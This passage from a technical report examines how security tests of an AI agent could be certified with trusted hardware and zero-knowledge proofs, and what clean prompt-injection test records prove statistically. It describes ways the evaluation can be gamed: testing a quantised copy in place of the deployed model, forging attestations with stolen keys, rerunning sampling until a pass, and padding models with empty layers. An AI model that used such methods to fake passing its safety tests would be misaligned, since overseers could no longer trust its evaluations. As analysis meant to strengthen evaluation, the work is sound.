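The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Because Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and have little memory, Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The first, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam. For XSum, the model wrote summaries, and they measured how similar these were to reference summaries. For ToxicChat, they counted toxic replies.

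For comparison, they ran the 4-bit model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Speeds and prices are per token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English.

| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
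| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices, running the test in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the CPU run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave roughly doubles the cost of the CPU run because it needs a larger rented machine. The rest of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

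Even a 48-fold difference in cost may not matter much for a certificate. If Parcel Helper's replies to the 3,000 attacks averaged 200 tokens, the test would produce 600,000 tokens, which would cost about $35 in the enclave and 72 cents on the GPU. Both amounts are trivial compared with the wages of human testers. The test would take nearly four days in the enclave and 50 minutes on the GPU. Memory is the more serious limit, since a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters is small by commercial standards.

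None of the three benchmarks measures resistance to a determined attacker. Only 1.78% of the prompts in ToxicChat, or about nine in 500, are jailbreak attempts, and nobody adjusted them in response to the model's replies. The prototype therefore shows that a TEE can run an automated test and attest to it. A stronger automated suite could go through the same steps.

Human attackers could work through step 6 instead, with an attestation for every message and reply. The attestations would prove that the conversations took place, but would not show how skilled the attackers were. The laboratory could also still leave out the conversations in which the attackers succeeded.

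### Testing a copy in place of the model

Schnabl and colleagues intend the preparation step to let a developer test the quantised copy and then deploy the full model. They write that the attestation helps convince others that the test of the copy is a valid approximation. The attestation proves only where the copy came from, so a developer can't submit an unrelated, better-behaved model, but the copy and the original may still respond differently to any particular message.

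Their evidence for similar behaviour is thin. Outside the enclave, they compared copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits with each other, but not with the full-precision model. Among answers the scorer could read, MMLU accuracy was 56.2% at 4 bits and 57.5% at 8. The 2-bit copy gave 10 toxic replies in 500, the 4-bit copy 12 and the 8-bit copy 11. In the main experiment, the full-precision model beat the 4-bit copy on MMLU by 7.5 percentage points, but it also had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the copy lost some points for answers in an unreadable format.

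Similar totals would not be enough to verify security. The enclave run gave 12 toxic replies and the GPU run 13, but these could be replies to entirely different prompts. If a message extracts an address from the full Parcel Helper model, the leak matters even if the copy resisted that message and failed on another. A developer could also cheat deliberately if they managed the reverse of Egashira and colleagues' quantisation attack, which would give them a copy that passes the test even though the original is harmful.

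The simplest remedy is to deploy the copy that the laboratory tested. The protocol allows this, and the check in step 6 then compares the deployed file directly with the tested one. The deployed system loses some quality, but the certificate no longer depends on an approximation.

### GPUs with their own TEEs

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have their own TEEs, so the model does not have to run on a CPU. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an H100 with an Intel TDX virtual machine. The two exchange keys at the start, and the virtual machine includes the GPU's attestation in its own evidence. PAL\*M can attest to training, quantisation, evaluation and chat sessions. For an evaluation, the evidence contains hashes of the model, its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the test data and the score.

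The design also deals with a way of cheating on large test sets. The owner of the machine controls its disk, and could swap hard questions for easy ones after the TEE had hashed them. If the test data fits in protected memory, the TEE loads it all and hashes it once. Otherwise, PAL\*M hashes each item together with its position at the moment it reads the item, and multiplies the hashes:

> fingerprint = h(item 1, position 1) × h(item 2, position 2) × …

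The software multiplies modulo a large prime number, which keeps the product to a fixed size. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the software can read the items in random order and still get the same fingerprint for the whole set. Replacing an item with a different one changes the fingerprint.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the overhead on MMLU with three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Hashing and attestation took up 0.9% to 2.5% of the running time when the test data was in memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when the software read it from disk. Parcel Helper's 3,000 attacks would easily fit in memory. The baseline was a TDX machine that did no hashing or attestation, so these figures exclude any overhead from TDX itself.

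Attesting to single answers adds more overhead. One question to the Llama model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the software first hashed the model. Over a simulated session of 50 prompts, the extra work took up about 11% of the running time. A service that attests to its answers would therefore save time by hashing the model once and keeping it loaded.

PAL\*M assumes that the model fits into the memory of one GPU, and the largest commercial models don't. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest quantising a model that is too big. This is harmless if the developer also deploys the quantised version, but if the developer deploys the original, the deployed model is again untested.

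Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's part of the system. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), customers can turn on the protection without changing their software, but detailed specifications are scarce. Slides from IBM Research and Ohio State University (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to verifying NVIDIA's security claims.

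Like earlier attestation systems, PAL\*M records the software only at start-up and would miss later tampering. Such tampering is a real risk in a security test, which deliberately feeds the software hostile input. EVOLVE, a later system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, tries to detect it. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that almost all writes to memory, and all jumps to addresses computed at run time, pass through a monitor. The monitor keeps a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 if any code interferes with an operation it doesn't belong to, and the attestation includes this flag. In their tests, which did not include a language model, programs took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks.

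All these prototypes test models by themselves, whereas Parcel Helper is an agent with filters, tools and a database. To certify the agent, the laboratory would also have to load the filters and the serving software into the TEE and provide an imitation of the order database. The attested manifest would list the imitation, so a reader would still need some reason to think that the real lookup tool has the same permissions. Some of this is already done commercially. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt Microsoft has approved.

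### The physical attacks of 2025

An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that recovered secrets from TEEs using a device placed between a server's memory and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM targeted Intel's SGX on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to current memory, and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

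*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a common weakness. With a given key, server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and learn from them. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers gave up the stronger encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

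Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status. With that key, they could sign any attestation for software that had never run in a TEE. They also ran programs without any TEE protection and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

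The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as flaws to be fixed. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public notice of a vulnerability. It pointed to an optional integrity check on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in current processors.

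This position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre, because the likely attackers can't reach the machine. But with a test certificate, the developer has the strongest motive to forge a pass and may own the machine. PAL\*M and EVOLVE explicitly exclude physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access and rely on memory encryption to stop them. They hoped to extend the design to the affected Intel and AMD servers, where relying on memory encryption now looks unsafe.

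A certificate should therefore state where the test ran. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because the attacker has to install a device. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs now check that the hardware is in a secure cloud, or accept only particular processors from an approved list. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines during attestation. These measures again require some trust in the company that guards the building, although a large cloud provider has less reason than the developer to fake a pass for Parcel Helper.

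Guards are not enough to protect every chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to recover a root attestation secret from EPYC Milan, an older line of AMD server processors.

### Certificates signed with a stolen key

Suppose that Parcel Helper passed its test in a TEE on 14 September, someone stole that machine's attestation key in October, and the manufacturer found out in November. The September attestation is genuine, but its signature can no longer prove that, because the thief can produce equally valid signatures with any date. The log entry of 14 September shows that the attestation existed before the theft, but only to readers who know when the theft happened. They can't learn this from the machine's trusted status, because the machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had that status too.

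The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, after which readers should reject everything signed with it, including the genuine result. Until then, a reader who accepts any valid key from the manufacturer will also accept a forged pass for a system that nobody tested. If the certificate names the approved machine, a thief needs that machine's key. Having the laboratory sign the certificate with its own key, as in the specimen, also makes forgery harder, because a forger then has to steal two unrelated keys or find a dishonest laboratory.

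Replacing the September certificate is fairly easy if the developer has kept the tested version, because the laboratory can run the same suite on another machine for about $35 at the prototype's prices. Leaked secrets are harder to deal with. Developers and laboratories send their files to any machine whose attestation passes their checks, so a thief with a valid key could make an ordinary computer look like a TEE and collect both the model and the tests. The laboratory would then have to write a new suite, and the developer could not make the weights secret again.

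## Verifying a test with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let anyone confirm that a secret model passed a test without trusting a chip manufacturer. It relies on mathematics instead of hardware, so there is no hardware key to steal. The main drawback is computing time, which until recently made such proofs impractical for all but tiny language models.

### Proving a score of 95 out of 100

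Suppose a developer wants to prove that its secret model answered at least 95 of 100 published questions correctly. The developer is the prover, and anyone who checks the proof is a verifier.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the model's weights and some random data. The commitment fixes the weights, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that match it. The random data stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights, which a plain hash would allow. The developer then runs the model on the questions and computes a proof of this statement:

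> The weights behind this commitment, run on these 100 questions, give at least 95 of the published answers.

The proof system needs three properties:

- Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that passes the check.
- Soundness means that if the model scored only 94, the developer has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.
- Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The verifier doesn't even learn which questions the model got wrong.

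It may seem odd that someone can check a huge computation without repeating it. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and there is a quick way to catch a wrong product. Suppose the prover multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the second row of the product is (43, 51). The correct row is (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, r and s, and combines the claimed row into 43r + 51s. The verifier also combines the rows of the second matrix into 5r + 6s and 7r + 8s, then applies the row (3, 4) to these:

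> 3(5r + 6s) + 4(7r + 8s) = 43r + 50s

The two results differ unless s is zero. If s can take two billion values, the check has a one in two billion chance of missing the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the multiplication.

Real systems use more elaborate checks, in which the verifier never sees the matrices. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prover rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. For other functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

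A prover who knew r and s in advance could choose errors that cancel out. The usual solution is to compute the random numbers by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so that changing any claim changes the numbers too. The prover and verifier then don't have to exchange messages, so the developer can publish one file that anyone can check years later. This makes the proof publicly verifiable in the strict sense.

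### The first evaluation proofs

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to whole tests. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no exchange of messages.) The paper's software converts a model into a list of arithmetic conditions and creates two files, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the model on the test set and makes a separate proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights, which shows that one model gave all the answers.

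The developer then combines the proofs into a claim about the score. The simplest way is to publish them in a bundle, so that readers can calculate the score themselves. South and colleagues point out that a rival could train a copycat model on the published answers. The developer can prevent this by instead publishing a further proof that reveals only the score. However, only the bundle lets readers look for weaknesses that the overall score may hide, such as a face recogniser's worse performance on some groups of people.

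After the test, a customer who receives a suspicious answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from the certified weights. Proving is slow, so South and colleagues suggest that providers answer at once, keep a small record and compute the proof later. The proof shows that the provider has the certified model and that the model can produce that answer. It doesn't show that the model produced it at the time, although a provider who often used another model would eventually fail a challenge.

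In 2024 the method was practical only for very small models. A network with 19,800 parameters (individual weights) took 3.1 seconds to prove. The largest language model in the timings, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte file to make proofs. Checking a proof took under three seconds. Language models generate one token at a time, and each token needed its own proof. At that rate, the 600,000 tokens in the earlier Parcel Helper test example would have taken one machine about 53 years, though many machines could have shared the work.

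The proof system also relied on a setup in which participants generate secret random numbers and then destroy them. Anyone who kept these numbers could forge proofs. Usually many people contribute, because the setup is secure if even one of them destroys their share. Some newer proof systems don't need this setup.

South and colleagues acknowledge that developers can still train for a published test. The laboratory can help prevent this by revealing its attacks only after the developer has recorded its commitment in a transparency log, when it is too late to train against them. The laboratory needs new attacks for each test, because the developer has to see the prompts to run the model on them.

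Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) address selective reporting in a similar way in *ZK-SR117*. In their design, a number that the bank doesn't control determines which loan applications enter the test, so the bank can't pick favourable ones. Their trial used a fixed published number. They proved the gap between groups in a credit model's decisions over 32,768 real mortgage applications, using 32 proofs that took under four seconds each. The proved figure was within 0.0029 of the true one. Proofs of statistics over large test sets are therefore already fast for small models.

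### Proofs about training data

A test score gives little information about how a model was trained. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that extends zero-knowledge proofs to training. The trainer commits to the training data and the order in which training will use it, then proves that each training step followed the stated method, starting from random weights or a public model. A second proof covers an audit function, which is any agreed calculation on the data or the finished model. Both proofs include a hash of the weights, which links the audit to the training.

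For a security certificate, the audit function could check that the training data contained none of the 100 test questions, but the developer might still have trained the model on reworded versions. ZKAudit also doesn't protect against data poisoning, because a proof that the developer trained honestly on a committed dataset doesn't show that the dataset was free of poisoned data.

According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, ZKAudit supports the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model, both far smaller than today's language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training work for language models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving that work for a 512-token sample took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so at these speeds they could prove only a tiny sample of a training run.

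### Proving times for language models

Proofs of a model's answers have advanced much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference and 2.36 seconds to check the proof.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. Solberg puts the cost of the proof at 6.4 cents at public rental prices. If Parcel Helper ran on this model and each of its 3,000 test conversations filled 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost about $192 and take just over three days on one GPU.

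However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. As it stands, Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Anyone with enough hardware could repeat a published test on such a model, so the proof mainly saves them the expense of doing so.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg reports that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for any one token. With one GPU, it handles sequences of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second, so it could process 3,000 such sequences in just under eight hours. By default, though, each proof checks only the token that follows the sequence. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser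 standard.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | By default, the token after a 1,024-token sequence | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

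The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the table shows only the general trend. Some published figures are projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete model blocks only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. FlashProve may not hold the record for size, because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

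Developers rarely disclose the sizes of their leading commercial models, so outsiders can't say exactly how far proofs are from covering them. Sequence length is another gap, since an agent may read hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task, while Sable's longest reported sequence is 16,384 tokens. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026 to sell such proofs, has a similar limit, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Longer sequences take disproportionately more computation, because the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the square of the length. A Sable proof already takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

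Commercial services also run models on floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds at each step, so the results can vary with the order of the calculations. But proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. As with a quantised copy, the developer should therefore deploy the version that the proof covers.

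In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead tries to prove the original floating-point run. The provider records the run, and the proof checks a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider who secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is too weak for Parcel Helper's test, because an address takes up only a few tokens. The provider can choose stricter settings, at greater cost, but Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

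### What the proofs leave out of an agent

All these proofs cover the model's calculations, but the certificate is supposed to cover an agent. Several parts of the agent are missing from some or all of the proofs.

Solberg reports that FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice of each next token. This gives a dishonest developer an easy way to cheat. Suppose Parcel Helper leaks an address in one attack out of 1,000 on average, depending on the random choices. It would get through all 3,000 attacks without a leak about 5% of the time. A developer who controlled the random numbers could repeat the test until the agent passed, which would take about 20 attempts on average, and prove only the passing run. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. In a certification test, the laboratory could supply this value after the developer has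 committed to the weights.

Tools and web access are harder to cover. A proof can show that the model gave a certain reply after receiving a certain database record or web page, but not that the database returned that record, that the page existed or that its contents were true. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee, and the first version also excludes content from other models, such as separate filters.

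A proof may leave out even the step that turns text into tokens. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out when proving the scores of reward models (models that rate other models' replies). The system could still help with security tests in which a model judges the replies. Proving a score took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Liao and colleagues also found that a valid proof can be attached to the wrong claim. They took an ordinary proof of a model's output and altered the surrounding details in six ways. The proof remained valid each time because it didn't refer to those details. A certificate's proof should therefore cover the hashes of the test suite and scoring rules as well as the commitment to the model. Otherwise a developer could present a pass on an old suite as a pass on the new one.

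### Hollow models

A valid proof can still mislead readers about the model behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) considers a provider who publishes a model's architecture, including its number of layers, but keeps the weights secret. Customers who see a valid proof may assume they are paying for a model of the stated size.

A dishonest provider can start with a small model and add layers that do nothing. In a typical language model, each layer calculates an adjustment and adds it to the numbers it received. If the weights that produce the adjustment are all zero, the layer passes the numbers on unchanged. The provider commits to the padded model but answers customers with the small one. Both models give the same answers, so the provider can use the padded model to prove any answer the small one gave. Gong and colleagues also make models look wider by storing several copies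 of the same internal numbers.

They tested this on a model with 6 layers and a width of 512, which they padded to 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The padding did not change the provider's serving time, whereas a genuine model of the larger size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Proving the padded model took about as much work as proving the genuine one.

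The attack undermines claims about a model's size and about how much computing went into an answer, but it does not break the cryptography or invalidate the test claim. If the padded model resisted 3,000 attacks, so did the small model that customers use, because their outputs are identical. The reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to cheat this way, since many users judge a model by the quality of its answers. A security certificate should likewise rest on how the system behaved under attack. Padding matters more if a regulator or a customer relies on a model's stated size.

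Gong and colleagues offer only partial remedies. Providers could prove that certain weights are not all zero, but this takes more computation, and an attacker could probably find other weights that have the same effect. Auditors could look for suspicious behaviour, for example by switching off parts of the model to see whether the answers change. Trusted hardware could also help. If a TEE runs the full declared model for every customer, the padding saves the provider no work unless the approved software skips the empty layers.

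### Proofs compared with trusted hardware

The hardware figures below come from the prototypes in the previous section.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What readers must trust | The mathematics and the checking software; in some systems, also the setup | The chip's manufacturer, the approved software and whoever guards the machine |
| Cost | Tens of times the cost of running the model | From a few per cent extra on a GPU to about double on a CPU |
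| Secrecy | Hides the weights from readers; the developer sees the tests | Can hide the weights from the laboratory and the tests from the developer |
| Largest model shown | At least 400.7 billion parameters | About 8 billion in the test prototypes, which is not a limit of the technology |
| If the method breaks | A developer could forge passes; a failure of zero knowledge could expose the weights | A thief could forge passes and collect both the weights and the tests |

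The main argument for proofs is about trust. Song objects that TEEs depend on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the protocol works only on particular chips. Some AI companies run their models on other kinds of chip, such as Google's TPUs. Gong and colleagues go further, writing that TEEs lack public verifiability. That seems too strong, because anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check a published attestation.

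Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs and can run ordinary software, including an agent's filters and tools. Uddin and colleagues favour proofs for bank supervision but concede that TEEs are simpler to deploy today. They call the choice a policy decision that their technical results can't settle.

Proofs also depend on software that few people can check. Systems that work modulo a prime are prone to a subtle error in which wrong arithmetic passes the check. Modulo 7, for example, 15 and 1 count as the same number, so a careless check would accept 3 × 5 = 1. Sable needs limits on every intermediate number to prevent this. Anthropic's developers had a proof-checking program confirm the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but they checked the software that carries it out only by testing it.

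Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only the calculations along one path through the network. It takes milliseconds but reveals the values on that path. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that proves only a random sample of answers.

A laboratory could combine this kind of sampling with hardware by running all 3,000 attacks in a TEE and asking for proofs of 100 chosen at random. If the developer had forged 30 results, the sample would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If it had hidden only one leaked address, the sample would miss it nearly 97% of the time. Sampling can therefore catch a developer who replaced the whole model, but it is poor evidence that no attack succeeded. To show that, the developer would have to prove all 3,000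 results.

A stronger combination would run the prover inside a TEE. The laboratory could then send its attacks to the TEE encrypted, without the developer seeing them. The published proof would show that the result was correct even if someone later stole the hardware key, although the thief might still learn the attacks or the weights. The machine would need a lot of memory, since FlashProve's prover uses about 260 gigabytes in addition to the GPU's own.

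## What a passed test shows about untested inputs

Suppose a zero-knowledge proof confirms that Parcel Helper was tested on all 3,000 attacks and leaked no address. Customers and attackers will send it other messages, so a reader of the certificate needs to know how often it would leak an address in response to those. Statistical methods can estimate that rate, but only under assumptions that security tests rarely meet.

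### The bound from 3,000 clean tests

Assume that the agent leaks an address in a fraction p of attacks, and that the laboratory picks each attack independently and at random. The agent then resists one attack with probability 1 − p, and all n attacks with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

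This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in a million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 129 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 0.1% of attempts reveal an address, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that a limit of one in a billion takes roughly three billion.

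Published tests are often much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

The limit means that an agent with a leak rate above 0.1% would pass less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the leak rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability. How likely a certified agent is to have a higher rate also depends on how likely that was before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of possible rates. If an agent's rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean tests multiply the odds of the worse rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence against it. By the same formula, 3,000 clean tests multiply the odds by 0.22, so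 if both rates were equally likely at the start, the worse one still has an 18% chance.

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, applied such calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 12% chance of passing that suite and a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a pass below 5%. Kaur concludes that existing suites are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare ones.

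The main obstacle to larger suites is writing enough attacks that differ sufficiently to count as separate tests. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since running 3 million attacks on Parcel Helper would cost about $720 at the GPU prices used earlier.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only to the kind of input that the laboratory sampled. If all 3,000 attacks were in English, the bound does not cover how often the agent leaks in Welsh. Kaur compared two test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that attacks should differ from ordinary questions, so this is weaker evidence against the suites than it may seem. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Real attackers also choose their messages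 to succeed, so even a perfect sample of last year's attacks might not represent next year's.

Results can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A certificate that gave only the coding result would be accurate but could badly mislead a customer who used the graphical interface.

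Tests in a suite also tend to resemble each other. Suppose the laboratory produced its 3,000 attacks by wording 120 tricks in 25 ways each. If the agent always responded the same way to all 25 versions of a trick, the suite would amount to only 120 tests, and the limit would be 2.5%. Most suites fall between this extreme and full independence. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per trick and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 attacks count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.34%. Kaur regards this correction as approximate. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found none that gave the information needed to make it.

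Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers therefore can't work out the rate per response.

Repeated attacks are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with the 38% expected if attempts were independent. This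 is probably because the models nearly always resist some attacks and rarely resist others. An average therefore understates the risk from the attacks that work best. If one message in 1,000 always extracts an address from Parcel Helper, an attacker who finds it can use it as often as they like.

When an attack takes several steps, a clean test record on each step is hard to convert into a limit on the chance that the whole attack succeeds. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that attempts a dangerous four-step task. In testing, the agent tried each step ten times and failed every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record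 supports the same limit for only ten attempts. The arithmetic would also apply to a human attacker, provided that their chance of success at each step never rose above the chance in the test, but attackers who learn from their failures would break that condition.

The bound also depends on accurate scoring. If the scoring program misses half of all leaks, the bound on the true leak rate doubles to 0.2%. If it misses every leak of one kind, such as addresses written backwards, the test gives no bound for that kind. A program that reads only the chat would miss an address that the agent sent to the attacker by email.

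*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) judges agents by their observable effects, not by their own reports. Its system, VERA, runs an agent in an isolated environment and records its tool calls. A small program then checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether the agent exposed a protected password. A language model writes these programs, so they may contain mistakes, but they always give the same verdict on the same evidence. In tests of four agent frameworks, average attack success rates reached 93.9% when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tools' results.

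### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced these limits long before anyone tested language models. Civil aviation required some equipment to have less than a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

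Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because frequent faults tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them brings smaller improvements. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. A company that repeatedly tests Parcel Helper and patches the leaks should expect the same pattern.

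Suppose tests show that at most one attack in 1,000 gets past Parcel Helper's filter, and that at most one in 1,000 succeeds against its model. Multiplying these rates gives a limit of one in a million for attacks that get past both, but only if the filter and the model fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Similarly, a message disguised well enough to pass the filter may also be more likely to succeed against the model. To establish the one-in-a-million limit, the laboratory would have to test the two together, which again takes about 3 million attacks.

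Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much evidence from outside the test could add to confidence in a system. They used Bayesian statistics, in which observers start with a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. An observer who knows nothing else about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it fails in the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, if 3,000 attacks cause no leak, there is an even chance that another 3,000 from the same source would cause at least one.

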